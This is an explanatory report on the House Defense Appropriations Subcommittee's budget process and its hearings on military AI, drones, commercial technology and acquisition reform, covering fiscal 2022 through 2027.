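# House Defense Appropriations Subcommittee Hearings on Defense Innovation and Emerging Technology

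## How the subcommittee's hearings fit into the defense budget

The House Appropriations Subcommittee on Defense, which the defense press calls HAC-D, writes the House version of the yearly bill that funds the US military. It first holds hearings where senior officials and officers defend their budgets. Members ask about artificial intelligence, drones and commercial technology, along with ships, pay and recruiting. The subcommittee is one of twelve in the House Appropriations Committee, each responsible for one spending bill, and the Senate has a matching set. The subcommittees' power comes from Article I of the Constitution, which forbids the Treasury to pay out money without an appropriation made by law.

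The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a short guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff, lists what the subcommittee funds, which includes the Army, the Navy and Marine Corps, the Air Force and Space Force, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the defense agencies and intelligence. Its bill covers research and equipment purchases, the accounts that matter most for new technology. It does not cover military construction and family housing, which a separate subcommittee funds, or nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy, which another subcommittee funds.

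Ken Calvert, a California Republican, has chaired the subcommittee since 2023. Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, is its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. They held the reverse roles in 2021–22, so the same two people have led the questioning since 2021. Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats from January 2027, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Midterm Elections Augur Oversight Shift* (2026). Calvert won re-election, as ABC News' *Republican Ken Calvert wins reelection to U.S. House* (2026) reported, but he will lose the chair because the majority party fills it.

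### Appropriators and authorizers

The subcommittee and the House Armed Services Committee question many of the same people about many of the same programs, but they have different roles in the budget. Armed Services writes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy and recommends funding levels. The subcommittee drafts the defense appropriations bill, which provides the money, so a program can be authorized and still have no funding.

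Policy on how the Pentagon organizes itself and buys things belongs mostly to the Armed Services Committee. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on the authorization bill explains that the committee chairman's draft covers both subjects. The committee also has a subcommittee for Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, which appears on the site that carries the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026). The Appropriations Committee has no equivalent, because one panel of 17 members handles the whole defense bill. An official whose job is innovation therefore has an obvious place to testify before Armed Services but not before Appropriations.

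Defense authorization and appropriations bills move through Congress in parallel. The House Armed Services Committee approved its fiscal 2027 authorization bill on June 4, 2026 (Roll Call, *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026), about three weeks before the full House Appropriations Committee approved the spending bill. McDougall (2026) noted in *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* that four committees, these two and their Senate counterparts, rework the same request.

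### One budget year, from request to law

A federal fiscal year starts on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations* (2026) traces fiscal 2026 in detail. That year shows both the normal budget sequence and how loosely Congress and the White House now follow it.

The President's request is due on the first Monday in February. For fiscal 2026 the administration released it in pieces between May 2 and June 26, 2025. The House committee reported its bill on June 16, before the last piece arrived. The committee's funding tables had no column for the request and used the previous year's figures for comparison instead.

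Hearings normally follow the budget request. In the same months, House members who do not sit on the committee submit their own proposals for funding and instructions. Calvert (2026) said in *Calvert Remarks at Defense Member Day (As Prepared)* that there are thousands of these a year. He had invited every House member to testify publicly at Member Day on March 19, 2026, but none had asked to.

The full committee then divides its total among the twelve subcommittees, setting a ceiling for each. These ceilings can be enforced because a member can object on the floor to any amendment that would exceed one. Once the defense ceiling is fixed, more money for an AI program generally means less for something else in the bill.

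The subcommittee then holds a markup, a meeting at which it amends and approves its draft. Markups are often closed to the public. Defense Daily reported a closed markup for fiscal 2023, and the Congressional Research Service records another for fiscal 2025, on June 5, 2024, when the subcommittee approved the bill by voice vote. A voice vote in a closed markup leaves no public record of how each member voted. The public record resumes at the full committee, which can take roll-call votes on amendments and sends the bill to the House with a written report. For fiscal 2026, the committee approved the bill 36–27 on June 12, 2025, and the House passed it 221–209 on July 18.

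The Senate committee approved a larger version on July 31, but the full Senate never took it up. Negotiators, who usually come from the two defense subcommittees, settled the differences, and leaders released the agreed text in January 2026 as part of a four-bill package. After the House and Senate each passed a version of the package, the House accepted the Senate's changes on February 3 by a vote of 217–214. The President signed it the same day, four months into the fiscal year it was meant to fund.

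Sometimes the House does not vote on the subcommittee's bill. For fiscal 2023, the House Appropriations Committee approved the bill 32–26, but the House took no further action on it (Towell and Keys 2024, *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2023*). Negotiators wrote a final version, which Congress passed in December 2022 in one package with the eleven other spending bills.

The House figures are best read as an opening position. The table shows the amounts, in billions of dollars, for the two accounts that matter most for technology. The fiscal 2023 figures are from Towell and Keys, and the fiscal 2026 figures are from the Congressional Research Service.

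| Account | Request | House bill | Senate draft | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement, fiscal 2023 | 144.9 | 143.9 | 156.7 | 162.2 |
| Research and development, fiscal 2023 | 130.1 | 131.7 | 134.6 | 139.8 |
| Procurement, fiscal 2026 | 153.1 | 174.0 | 171.3 | 167.5 |
| Research and development, fiscal 2026 | 142.0 | 147.7 | 140.5 | 145.9 |

The final fiscal 2023 law provided $18.3 billion more for procurement than the House committee had proposed. For fiscal 2026, the House wanted more research money than the Senate did, and the two sides agreed on an amount in between.

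### What report language can and cannot do

The bill is mostly sums of money and legal conditions. The accompanying report contains the committee's reasoning and most of its detailed instructions. In it, the committee may tell an office to brief its members, explain a delay or produce a plan by a certain date. The Congressional Research Service describes these passages as guidance and directives to agencies, and notes that members cannot amend a report directly on the floor.

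Report language is not statute, so ignoring it does not by itself break the law. Agencies usually follow it anyway because the people who wrote it will write next year's bill.

The joint explanatory statement that accompanies the final House–Senate agreement, not the House report, settles which instructions and funding tables apply. When Congress skips a formal conference committee, it has to give a substitute document the same standing. It did so for fiscal 2023, when, as Towell and Keys note, the text gave the substitute the same force in dividing up the money as a conference committee's statement. Anyone tracing an instruction from a hearing has to check the final statement or its substitute, because an instruction that appears only in the House report may have been changed or dropped.

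### The offices that handle new technology

Several Pentagon offices often come up in discussions of military AI. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering is the department's chief technology officer; Heidi Shyu held the post under President Biden, and Emil Michael holds it in 2026. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), based in Silicon Valley, brings commercial technology into military use. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) is responsible for getting the department to adopt data and AI, and "CDAO" also refers to that official's office. Each military department has a service acquisition executive, the senior civilian responsible for buying its weapons and systems.

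Documents from 2026 often refer to the Department of Defense as the Department of War, a secondary name that an executive order introduced on September 5, 2025. Congress still titled the fiscal 2026 law the Department of Defense Appropriations Act.

These offices struggle most often with transition, the move from a working prototype to a funded program that troops use. Many prototypes fail at this stage, which people in the field call the "valley of death". Timing is part of the cause. The department builds each request over a two-year cycle, as Towell and Keys point out, so a prototype that does well in a trial this spring may be too late for the request now before Congress. It then needs money from another source or an increase that Congress adds on its own initiative, or it has to wait for a later request.

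### When the year begins without a budget

If no spending law is ready by October 1, Congress can pass a continuing resolution (CR), a stopgap that typically lets agencies keep spending at about last year's rate. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, found in *Defense Budget* (2026) that the Defense Department had worked under a CR in 37 of the last 49 fiscal years. In fiscal 2025 a CR lasted the entire year for the first time in the military's history, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

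Funding at last year's rate under a continuing resolution (CR) can be tolerable for a mature program, but the conditions attached are harder on new technology. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Impact of Continuing Resolutions on DoD Acquisition Programs* (2025) explains that CRs prevent the department from starting new programs and from raising production rates. These limits affect a prototype that is ready to become a program, which counts as a new start, and a drone maker that is ready to go from a small batch to a large one, which requires a higher production rate. Officials can ask Congress for an exception, called an "anomaly," but the project then has to compete for a place on a short list.

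A program can also lack a previous year's budget to continue. Golden Dome, the planned national missile defense shield, got most of its money from a 2025 law that Republicans passed through reconciliation, a separate budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The continuing resolution (CR) does not extend that money. *Congress Passes Short-Term Funding, Putting DOD's $1.5T Budget on Hold* (Hadley, 2026) reported that Golden Dome's director, General Michael Guetlein, complained, "I don't have a topline to fall back to."

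The damage CRs do is harder to measure than the complaints suggest. Of 74 acquisition programs that GAO surveyed, 36 reported effects on their schedules, such as late contracts or late deliveries. GAO also found that in years with long CRs, the department committed research and procurement money more slowly at first and faster later, which can overload contracting offices. But the available data were often not good enough to measure the effects precisely, and much of the evidence comes from officials who have reason to dislike CRs. The ban on new starts is more certain because it is written into the law.

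A full-year continuing resolution also shifts power from the appropriators to the Defense Department. In an ordinary year, the appropriators draw up the line-by-line division of the money. The fiscal 2025 resolution required the department to draw up its own and send it to Congress within 45 days, after consulting the defense appropriators, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The subcommittee's fiscal 2027 bill provides $1.072 trillion, including $836 million to buy low-cost munitions from new entrants for the first time, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026). The full committee approved it 34–27 on June 24, according to Ripon Advance's *House appropriators pass Calvert’s FY 2027 defense spending bill* (2026). Since October, however, the department has been working under a continuing resolution (CR), from a base of $838.5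 billion, and a CR ordinarily blocks first-time purchases like this one. The CR expires on December 11, and another is the most likely next step, according to Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, an appropriator, expects one lasting into February or March. In that case, the new Congress, with Democrats controlling the House, would complete the appropriations.

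### What happens at a hearing

The House Appropriations Committee describes its budget hearings as sessions where agency leaders defend their funding needs. At the Navy and Marine Corps hearing on April 10, 2024, Calvert spoke first, followed by McCollum and then Tom Cole, who chairs the full committee. Calvert told the witnesses that their written testimony would go into the record and asked them to summarize it briefly. Members then take turns questioning the witnesses, usually for five minutes each, including answers. They can send written questions afterwards, and the committee can print the replies with the transcript. A detailed answer about a technical program may appear only in those replies, long after the hearing.

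The committee later publishes the open hearings in bound volumes. The House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 2025* contains five:

- Navy and Marine Corps
- Army
- Department of Defense
- National Guard and Reserve Forces
- Air Force and Space Force

None of the five hearings is devoted to research, innovation or AI. Technology comes up alongside everything else a service does. Calvert's opening statement at the Navy hearing covered ship retirements, late submarines, hypersonic missile tests, cost overruns and maintenance backlogs before two short paragraphs on drones and commercial technology. McCollum's opening covered the Arctic, the Pacific island compacts, recruiting and the Marine Corps audit, and did not mention technology. A member who wanted to ask about AI that morning had to use part of a short turn to question a Navy secretary or service chief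 who was there to defend a $258 billion budget.

The volumes also leave out a good deal. McCollum counted 18 hearings for the fiscal 2023 bill, "both public and classified", in a statement that Defense Daily quoted. For fiscal 2026, the Congressional Research Service counts six oversight hearings and seven classified sessions, so more than half of that year's meetings were closed to the public. The committee also details the budgets of the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence services in a classified annex, and the public bill includes those sums only in larger totals.

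## What members asked about AI and commercial technology, and what they were told

### How fast the military is adopting AI

At the department's budget hearing on May 11, 2022, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked the subcommittee for $1 billion for artificial intelligence. That was less than 1 percent of a request for more than $130 billion for research, development, testing and evaluation, which he described as the department's largest ever. He also singled out $250 million for 5G wireless, nearly $28 billion for space and $11 billion to protect networks and develop a cyber force, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 2023*. The amount requested does not show how widely the department was adopting AI, and in his spoken summary Austin did not connect the money to any system that troops would receive, or to a date.

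McCollum, then the subcommittee's chair, agreed that modernization mattered but pointed out that personnel, health, and operation and maintenance had made up 63 percent of the previous year's bill. She argued that a fleet of 355 advanced ships would be of little use if the Navy could not keep them in service. Calvert, then the ranking member, criticized "divest to invest", the practice of retiring older equipment to pay for newer. He thought it suited the Marine Corps but feared it would leave gaps elsewhere, because Congress could not simply hope that the new programs would meet the need. His objection applies to AI and drones as much as to ships, since money for unproven technology often comes from something that already works.

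At the Navy hearing on April 10, 2024, Calvert told the service's leaders that cheap drones, by then widely used in the war in Ukraine, could damage platforms worth millions of dollars. He said he was encouraged by Replicator, a department-wide effort to field cheap drones in large numbers, and Hellscape, a plan to fill the Taiwan Strait with drones if China invaded. When House appropriators wrote the fiscal 2025 bill, they sought a detailed plan for Replicator's second round, Inside Defense reported.

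The Navy's witnesses had little new money to offer. Secretary Carlos Del Toro promised to field "transformational technologies" as quickly as possible. Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the chief of naval operations, was more candid. She said that with growth of 0.7 percent under a legal spending cap, the Navy had prioritized near-term readiness, its suppliers and its people, and had accepted risk in future capabilities. Those capabilities could include the next submarine, destroyer and fighter, whose delays Cole had just complained about, as well as autonomous systems, so it is hard to know how much of the risk involved drones.

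Hal Rogers, a Kentucky Republican, then asked Del Toro for one area in which the Navy had changed its request because of China. Del Toro chose ships to carry Marines around the Pacific, although the question invited an answer about drones. He listed three large amphibious ships, in 2025, 2027 and 2029, and the first of a new class of medium landing ships in 2026. General Eric Smith, the commandant of the Marine Corps, briefly mentioned unmanned systems before returning to the medium landing ship. He put its first purchase in fiscal 2025, a year earlier than Del Toro had said. The House Appropriations Committee printed both dates.

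Cole asked more specific questions about drones on May 14, 2025. He said the department had made strides in experiments and prototypes, but the path to using unmanned systems on a large scale remained unclear. He wanted to know how the Navy was bringing them into the fleet, what they were expected to achieve, and when they would arrive. Because he asked this in his opening statement, no witness had to reply immediately. He spent his first turn of questions on nuclear communications aircraft, munitions and Force Design, the Marine Corps' reorganization into lighter, more dispersed units. Smith told him that Force Design was on schedule. He added that regional commanders had asked the Marines to speed up some capabilities, including the MQ-9, a large drone, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 2026*. Smith gave no delivery date, and the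 MQ-9 has been in American service since the 2000s.

A year later, on May 12, 2026, Dave Joyce, an Ohio Republican, asked Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth to assess the department's cyber workforce and advise what Congress could fund to improve it. The department competes with private employers for these specialists. Hegseth replied that the budget requested $20 billion for cyber offense and defense, and he described changes to make cyber part of ordinary warfighting, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Hegseth on the Hill* (2026). The $20 billion figure does not describe the state of the workforce, and at least as the committee summarized the exchange, Hegseth did not say how many cyber jobs were vacant or whether the shortage was easing.

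### Why prototypes stall

The fullest answer about delay came in April 2024, when Rosa DeLauro, the full committee's senior Democrat, asked what continuing resolutions were doing to the department. The year's defense bill had passed more than five months late. Austin cited the ban on new programs and said that lost time can't be recovered. General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said there were about 400 things the military had been unable to do that year. He said he had spent about a third of his roughly 15 years as a general under continuing resolutions.

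Michael McCord, the department's comptroller, added that the stopgap had provided about $2 billion a month less than the request, an annual rate of about $25 billion. The stopgap hurt equipment purchases more than daily operations. His staff had also spent considerable time preparing for a full-year stopgap that never came.

These answers are better than most because they contain figures someone could check. But Brown's 400 items combined new programs, production increases and military construction, so the total does not show how many promising prototypes were waiting. Calvert then blamed the Senate for not passing its bills. DeLauro replied that people in the House had been saying a continuing resolution, or even a shutdown, would be great, and Calvert answered that none of them sat on the committee.

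Some delays come from technical failures rather than late budgets. At the Navy hearing that month, Calvert noted that the service had spent $4.3 billion developing a hypersonic weapon without a successful test. After three failed or abandoned attempts in a row, the Navy wanted to put off buying it for two years.

Cole raised a related problem with Brown. The Air Force was retiring its E-3 radar planes, many of them based in Oklahoma, faster than it could replace them with the newer E-7. Brown left the specifics to Air Force leaders, whom Cole was due to question the following week, but he described the steps: buy a basic aircraft, convert it, order the slow-to-make parts early, and train American crews with the Australians, who already fly it. Cole complained that the military had given up equipment on the assumption that its replacement would be ready, a problem Calvert had warned about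 in 2022. The House Appropriations Committee's record of these exchanges gives appropriators a fairly concrete reason to be wary when a service offers to trade existing weapons for prototypes.

In May 2025, Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat, asked Navy Secretary John Phelan why the Chinese and Japanese could build things on time and on budget when the United States could not. Phelan cited lost manufacturing, overdue repairs to piers and docks, and bureaucracy, and put part of the blame on the Navy's contracting staff. He said the Navy employed 56,000 people in acquisition and had handled 217,000 contracts the previous year. In the printed transcript, he calculates this as 34 contracts per person, or two a month, but his totals give about four per person for the year. The correct figure makes his case look stronger, though the number of contracts is a poor measure of workload because one may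 be for a submarine and another for office supplies.

McCollum, by contrast, told the same witnesses that the administration's cuts to civilian staff would slow contracting, because a program falls behind when the employee who should sign its contract has taken a buyout. DeLauro said the Navy Department was about to lose some 16,000 civilians. Phelan and McCollum could both be right, since an office can be badly organized and also short of experienced people. Neither Phelan's staffing totals nor McCollum's warning shows which problem is worse for someone trying to get a prototype into production.

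Cuellar also said the department had cut a data contract in his area, around San Antonio. The contract handled service members' records, including information for promotion boards. He believed the contractor was performing well and the work was necessary. To save hearing time, he asked for someone to follow up later, according to the House Appropriations Committee.

### Whether new companies can compete

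In April 2024, Calvert said that the Navy must continue to experiment with commercial technology. On May 14, 2025, he told a new set of Navy leaders that they "must do more than experiment". He said that private companies outside the traditional defense industry were developing much of the AI, autonomy and edge computing that the military needed. (Edge computing means processing data on or near a device, such as a drone, instead of in a distant data center.) He wanted the Navy to lower barriers for those companies and to field whatever worked, quickly and in large numbers.

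Phelan's opening statement restated the goal, offering relationships with private industry and access to "cutting-edge solutions". He was more useful in his answer to Cuellar, where he identified problems. He said the Navy could not always make its own repairs because it did not control the intellectual property in what it bought, and that its contracts had weak penalties for poor performance. He wanted "shared risk", with companies' profits proportional to the risk they took.

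That idea could help a startup that has already spent its own money on a working product. But a large contractor can absorb a penalty that would put a small firm out of business, and a company whose main asset is its software has good reason to resist giving up the rights to it. Phelan said the Navy would fix its contracting but that this would take time, and he promised to tell members "the good, the bad, and the ugly" along the way.

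Admiral James Kilby, the acting chief of naval operations, went further than Phelan on new weapons suppliers. When Cole asked about stocks of precision munitions for a war with a major power, Kilby said the Navy should look at other vendors, even if their missiles did not match existing specifications, because an effective missile was better than none. Cole welcomed the answer. It was a real concession, because most of the barriers that keep newcomers out of the munitions business begin with specifications.

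However, Kilby gave figures only for established weapons. Production of the SM-6 missile was rising from 125 a year to 300, and a restarted line would deliver ten Mark 48 torpedoes a month. According to the House Appropriations Committee's transcript, he gave no production figure in his answer for missiles from new vendors and no date by which the Navy would choose any.

Members can also promote a technology themselves. At the 2024 Navy hearing, John Carter, a Texas Republican, asked Smith whether the Marines had considered 3D printing runways and buildings on Pacific islands. Carter had watched companies print a house in two days. Smith said the Marines were printing aircraft parts and could lay temporary runways from matting, but he would not claim that they had begun printing runways. Carter pressed him, insisting that he was not promoting any company, and Smith gave his "commitment" that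 the Marines were experimenting with and looking into such things. Smith did not offer a date, a budget or a report back.

Steve Womack, an Arkansas Republican, asked that morning about a program the subcommittee had already funded. The Marines were building a medium-range air defense system around Tamir, an Israeli interceptor missile, and their own TPS-80 radar. Smith said the missile was light enough to move and had the range they needed, and he offered more detail about the radar in a classified setting. Womack said that a willingness to buy a proven capability was very important to the committee. Although this was not a startup's product, the exchange suggests that appropriators find it easiest to support something that exists, fills a stated need and does not require years of development.

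Phelan made a similar point in 2025 about factory technology. When McCollum asked when submarine production would return to two boats a year, he told her that South Korean shipyards used automation he had not seen in American ones. He said the work would require different training and that the machines still needed people to watch them, although many people thought automation would mean fewer jobs. He did not tell her when the Navy would have the machines.

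The war with Iran made the argument for cheap weapons more urgent in 2026. At the Army hearing on April 16, Calvert told Army Secretary Dan Driscoll and General Christopher LaNeve, the acting chief of staff, that recent fighting had shown the Army needed to field affordable munitions "at volume", according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Investing in Readiness* (2026). He said the most sophisticated munitions had also worked. Calvert had earlier focused on whether the military was trying new technology, and he now focused on whether it could buy enough of it.

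At the department's hearing on May 12, Calvert praised Hegseth and his deputy for seeking competition and new entrants. He also warned them about their own staff, telling Hegseth, "I promise you that there are bureaucrats who are trying to wait you out" (Calvert, 2026, *Calvert Remarks at Budget Hearing on Department of Defense*). He said the Pentagon would snap back to its old habits without persistent oversight. He listed innovation alongside munitions, shipbuilding and aviation as areas where questions remained about readiness for a major war, and he distinguished progress from delivery.

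Rogers asked about speed in the same hearing. He was concerned that the United States was competing with both China's weapons and the pace at which China could build and replace them. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, assured him that the department and its suppliers were working hard to close the gap. The House Appropriations Committee's account of his reply includes no production rate or deadline that Rogers could use to check progress a year later.

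The discussion quickly turned to the Iran war, according to 560 The Answer's *Hegseth gets bipartisan grilling on rising costs of the Iran war*. Calvert asked how the war was affecting military funding and weapons stocks, and McCollum pressed Hegseth on whether he had a plan to withdraw troops if Congress ordered it.

### Safeguards and human control

Calvert and McCollum both gave opening statements at the department hearing of May 2022 and the Navy hearings of April 2024 and May 2025. When they discussed new technology, they talked about its cost, its speed and whether it would arrive. Neither mentioned human control over autonomous weapons, the reliability of AI systems or limits on their use, and Calvert did not mention these in his May 2026 opening statement either. Opening statements don't cover everything that members go on to ask, but four years of them give a fair idea of the two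 leaders' priorities.

This is partly because the Armed Services Committee leads on policy. But appropriators can attach conditions to funding, and they do ask about control of weapons when they are worried about it.

At the Ukraine hearing of February 28, 2023, Calvert asked the witnesses to address rumors that American weapons were not reaching Ukrainian soldiers or were being sold on the black market. McCollum asked how the department made sure that equipment went to the right units. Celeste Wallander, an assistant secretary of defense, testified that the department had adapted its checks for wartime and that the government had seen no credible evidence of diversion outside Ukraine, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 2024*. Her assurance was narrower than Calvert's concern, since weapons could also be diverted inside the country.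 The two leaders' questions about who held the weapons and how the department knew would also apply to autonomous drones.

### The missing budget of 2025

At that same hearing, Calvert told a Democratic administration that the subcommittee would not write blank checks and that anyone who wanted money should bring a plan and enough detail to justify the request. Two years later, McCollum asked a Republican administration for much the same thing.

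By May 14, 2025, the administration had released only an outline, or "skinny", budget for fiscal 2026. McCollum told the Navy's leaders that she had been unable to discuss budget priorities in detail with any of the services. She had heard that the full budget might not come until June, when the subcommittee would begin writing its bill. Cole departed from his prepared remarks to say that she was "spot-on". He said the White House budget office needed to work faster if Congress was to have any chance of finishing on time, but he did not blame the witnesses.

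McCollum also asked Phelan when he could come back with a plan for submarine production that the members could use in dividing up the money. Phelan said he hoped to do so within a month or two, and asked for some leeway. He had given one of the few dates of the afternoon, but even a month was too late for the members to use the plan, because the full committee approved the bill on June 12.

The complaint grew sharper when Hegseth appeared on June 10, two days before that vote. McCollum told him that members lacked "the granular details" on programs that they needed to make effective decisions, and that this had consequences for national security. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported that the criticism came from both parties. The lack of detail matters more for new technology. A member can at least look up last year's contract for an aircraft carrier, but a new drone or software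 program may have no earlier budget line for comparison, and its cost can be hard to find within a larger research account.

The fiscal 2027 request split the money for some of the highest-priority programs between ordinary appropriations and mandatory funding, which Congress provides through separate legislation. Calvert objected on May 12, 2026, telling Hegseth that the same approach had left significant gaps in fiscal 2026 that the appropriators had to fill. He asked how the new request would produce "real and measurable improvements" in the military's ability to fight.

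## What research, innovation and acquisition officials testified

The officials who run the Pentagon's research, commercial technology and buying offices have mostly testified before other committees. Six of the subcommittee's printed volumes, covering parts of fiscal 2022 through 2026, list no hearing for the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, a DIU director, the service acquisition executives or the director of DARPA, the department's long-range research agency. In the public testimony that can be found, these officials appeared mainly before House Armed Services and twice before the Senate's defense appropriators.

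### The subcommittee's own sessions

The subcommittee may still have questioned research officials, since much of its work is closed. For fiscal 2024, the easiest year to check, the House Appropriations Committee (2023) counted six hearings and seven classified sessions between February and April 2023. The first printed volume for that fiscal year also contains six hearings: Ukraine, Members' Day, the department as a whole, the Army, the Air Force and Space Force, and the Navy and Marine Corps. If these are the same six, any session with research officials that spring was closed. The House Appropriations Committee calendar for March 2023 lists several meetings in room H-140 of the Capitol with no subject given.

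At public hearings, members have sometimes asked about an acquisition executive when none was there to testify. At the Air Force hearing of May 7, 2021, McCollum and Calvert questioned the acting secretary and two generals. McCollum complained that nobody had filled the post Congress had created for a senior civilian to oversee the buying of space systems. She said the work was too complex for someone to do part-time, and cited a missile-warning satellite program that had delivered nine years late. Calvert praised Will Roper, the Air Force's previous acquisition chief, for taking a new fighter from concept to prototype in one year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for 2022*. Both leaders evidently thought it mattered a great deal who held such a job.

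The closest thing to a dedicated innovation hearing was a "field proceeding" on military capabilities and next-generation innovation, which Calvert led on June 21, 2024. The event listing on the House Appropriations Committee's *Defense* page gives the subject but no witnesses. The session came too late to shape the committee's draft of the fiscal 2025 bill, which the full committee had approved on June 13. It could still have influenced floor amendments before the House passed the bill on June 28, the final negotiations or the next year's bill.

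Calvert (2026), in *Calvert Remarks at Field Hearing on Industrial Base and Workforce Development*, recalled that session and said the subcommittee reserves field hearings for its highest priorities. He was opening another one on September 4, 2026, at a college in Santa Clarita, California. The witnesses listed in the House Appropriations Committee's *Field Hearing Advisory* (2026) included Michael Cadenazzi, the assistant secretary for industrial base policy, along with a shipbuilding executive and the president of a technical college. Cadenazzi works on the Pentagon's buying side, but the hearing was about skilled trades. Calvert cited an estimate that the country would need 320,000 new welders by 2029, and noted that it predated the boom in data centers, which also need welders. Shipyards are therefore competing for workers with the companies building AI infrastructure.

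The Senate's defense appropriators have addressed the subject more directly. They held a hearing titled "Defense Innovation and Research" on April 13, 2021, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021). The witnesses were Barbara McQuiston, the acting research chief, and Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director. Lewis-Burke Associates' *Congressional Update* (2021) reported that members of both parties stressed the importance of high research spending. In 2024 the same senators questioned the department's acquisition leaders at a hearing listed on the committee's *Defense* page as "A Review of Select Department of Defense Acquisition Programs".

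Senate appropriators held these hearings even though the Senate, like the House, leaves innovation policy to its Armed Services Committee. That division of work is therefore a weaker explanation for the House's practice.

### Shyu and the budget calendar

On April 6, 2022, Heidi Shyu testified alongside Tompkins and DIU's director, Michael Brown, to a Senate Armed Services Committee panel chaired by Mark Kelly of Arizona. In May she testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about the fiscal 2023 budget.

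Questioned by Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, Heidi Shyu discussed the Defense Innovation Unit, which was then part of her office. She said the budget had been "pretty much baked" two weeks before she arrived. The fiscal 2024 budget was the first she could influence, and she promised members "a much stronger request" that year, according to ExecutiveGov's *Heidi Shyu Vows to Raise Funding for Defense Innovation Unit*.

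Shyu's answer shows how slowly the budget responds to a change of leadership. She took office as the department's chief technology officer in July 2021, but Congress did not finish the fiscal 2024 defense bill, the first she said she could influence, until March 2024. That was about 32 months later, or most of a presidential term.

Timing does not explain the size of the request, though. According to Defense Daily's *House Defense Appropriators Again Generous With Funding Recommendation For DIU*, the department asked for $104.7 million for DIU in fiscal 2024 and Congress provided $946.5 million. Even if the request was stronger than the previous one, it was about a ninth of what Congress provided. Shyu had a good reason not to raise DIU's budget in her first year, but by the next request, either she had asked for too little or others in the department had overruled her.

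The U.S. House of Representatives' *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* lists only one member, New York Democrat Joseph Morelle, as sending written questions after that 2022 hearing. He has since joined the defense appropriations subcommittee.

Shyu returned to House Armed Services on March 23, 2023, this time before its subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation (Shyu, 2023). The appropriations subcommittee, which would draft the bill funding her programs, held its own hearing that day.

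### What has to line up before a prototype becomes a program

On February 15, 2024, the full House Armed Services Committee heard from Shyu, who oversaw research; Doug Beck, who ran DIU; and William LaPlante, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who was the department's chief weapons buyer. Beck's written statement, *Outpacing China* (Beck, 2024), presented the three as partners in getting new technology to troops faster.

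They needed to be partners because a successful prototype becomes a program only when a contract, a requirement and money are in place in the same year, and different people control each one.

DIU can handle the contract fairly quickly, often by using an "other transaction", an agreement outside the normal procurement rules. If the company won its prototype agreement in a competition, the government can usually award it a production contract without holding another competition.

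The requirement is a formal statement by a military service that it needs the product. DIU cannot write one on the Army's behalf. Without one, a drone that performs well in every trial may still have no one in the Army's budget office to defend it.

To buy a new system, a service needs money in the right account and in the right year. Congress provides research and procurement funds separately, so a service generally cannot use the research money that paid for three prototypes to buy three thousand finished drones. If the Army approves the requirement for a drone after the budget request has closed, the startup that makes it may have to keep its engineers on the payroll for a year or more with no sales.

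At the 2024 Senate Appropriations hearing, LaPlante said the department had learned, or relearned, from the war in Ukraine how well it could contract when it needed to. He also reported progress on software, with about 60 programs using the "software pathway", a set of purchasing rules only a few years old, according to a recording of the hearing on Dailymotion.

The software pathway is for programs that will keep changing after troops receive them. The program office agrees on a short statement of needs with the software's users, delivers a first working version within about a year of starting to spend the money, and updates it at least once a year. Under the older approach, an office could spend years specifying a complete system before anyone used it. The pathway suits AI because an office must retest and often replace a model as the data, the threat and commercial technology change. Some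 programs mix the two approaches. LaPlante said the Army's integrated air and missile defense system used the pathway in a hybrid form.

The "middle tier" pathway is mainly for equipment that is close to ready. It has two tracks, each with a limit of five years:

- Rapid prototyping, in which the program must show a prototype that works in realistic conditions and that troops could use.
- Rapid fielding, in which production must begin within six months and finish within the five years.

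The Army had 35 programs on the middle tier at the time of the hearing. Both pathways let a program skip much of the department's traditional process for approving requirements, which can take years. Neither provides funding or lifts the ban on new starts under a continuing resolution. The figures of 60 and 35 count programs that had joined a pathway, so they do not show how many had delivered something troops used.

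The Army cited the M10 Booker, an armored vehicle with a large gun meant to give light infantry more firepower, as an example of success. The Army took competing prototypes through the middle tier and chose a winner in 2022, which was fast for an armored vehicle, but canceled the program in June 2025. The Booker weighed roughly 42 tons, which made it hard to move with the light units it was supposed to support. Speed did not cause the weight problem, but a shorter approval process gives officials fewer chances to ask whether the requirement still makes sense.

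Shelby Oakley, who directs GAO's work on contracting, told a House Oversight subcommittee on June 11, 2025, that the department needed "new iterative approaches" rather than simply to move faster (Oakley, 2025, *Defense Acquisition Reform*). In an iterative process, engineers build a basic version, let users try it and revise the design before large-scale production. That might have helped the Booker, provided the Army was willing to change the requirement when the early vehicles turned out too heavy.

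### Putting the innovation offices under one official

Beck returned to the House Armed Services Committee in May 2025. His draft statement, Beck (2024), in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*, is dated May 6, 2024, but its cover places the hearing in the first session of the 119th Congress, which began in January 2025. He testified with James Mazol, the acting research chief, and George Rumford, who ran the center that oversees the department's test ranges. The committee Democrats' *CITI Hearing* page lists prototypes, experiments, test ranges and transition among the hearing's topics.

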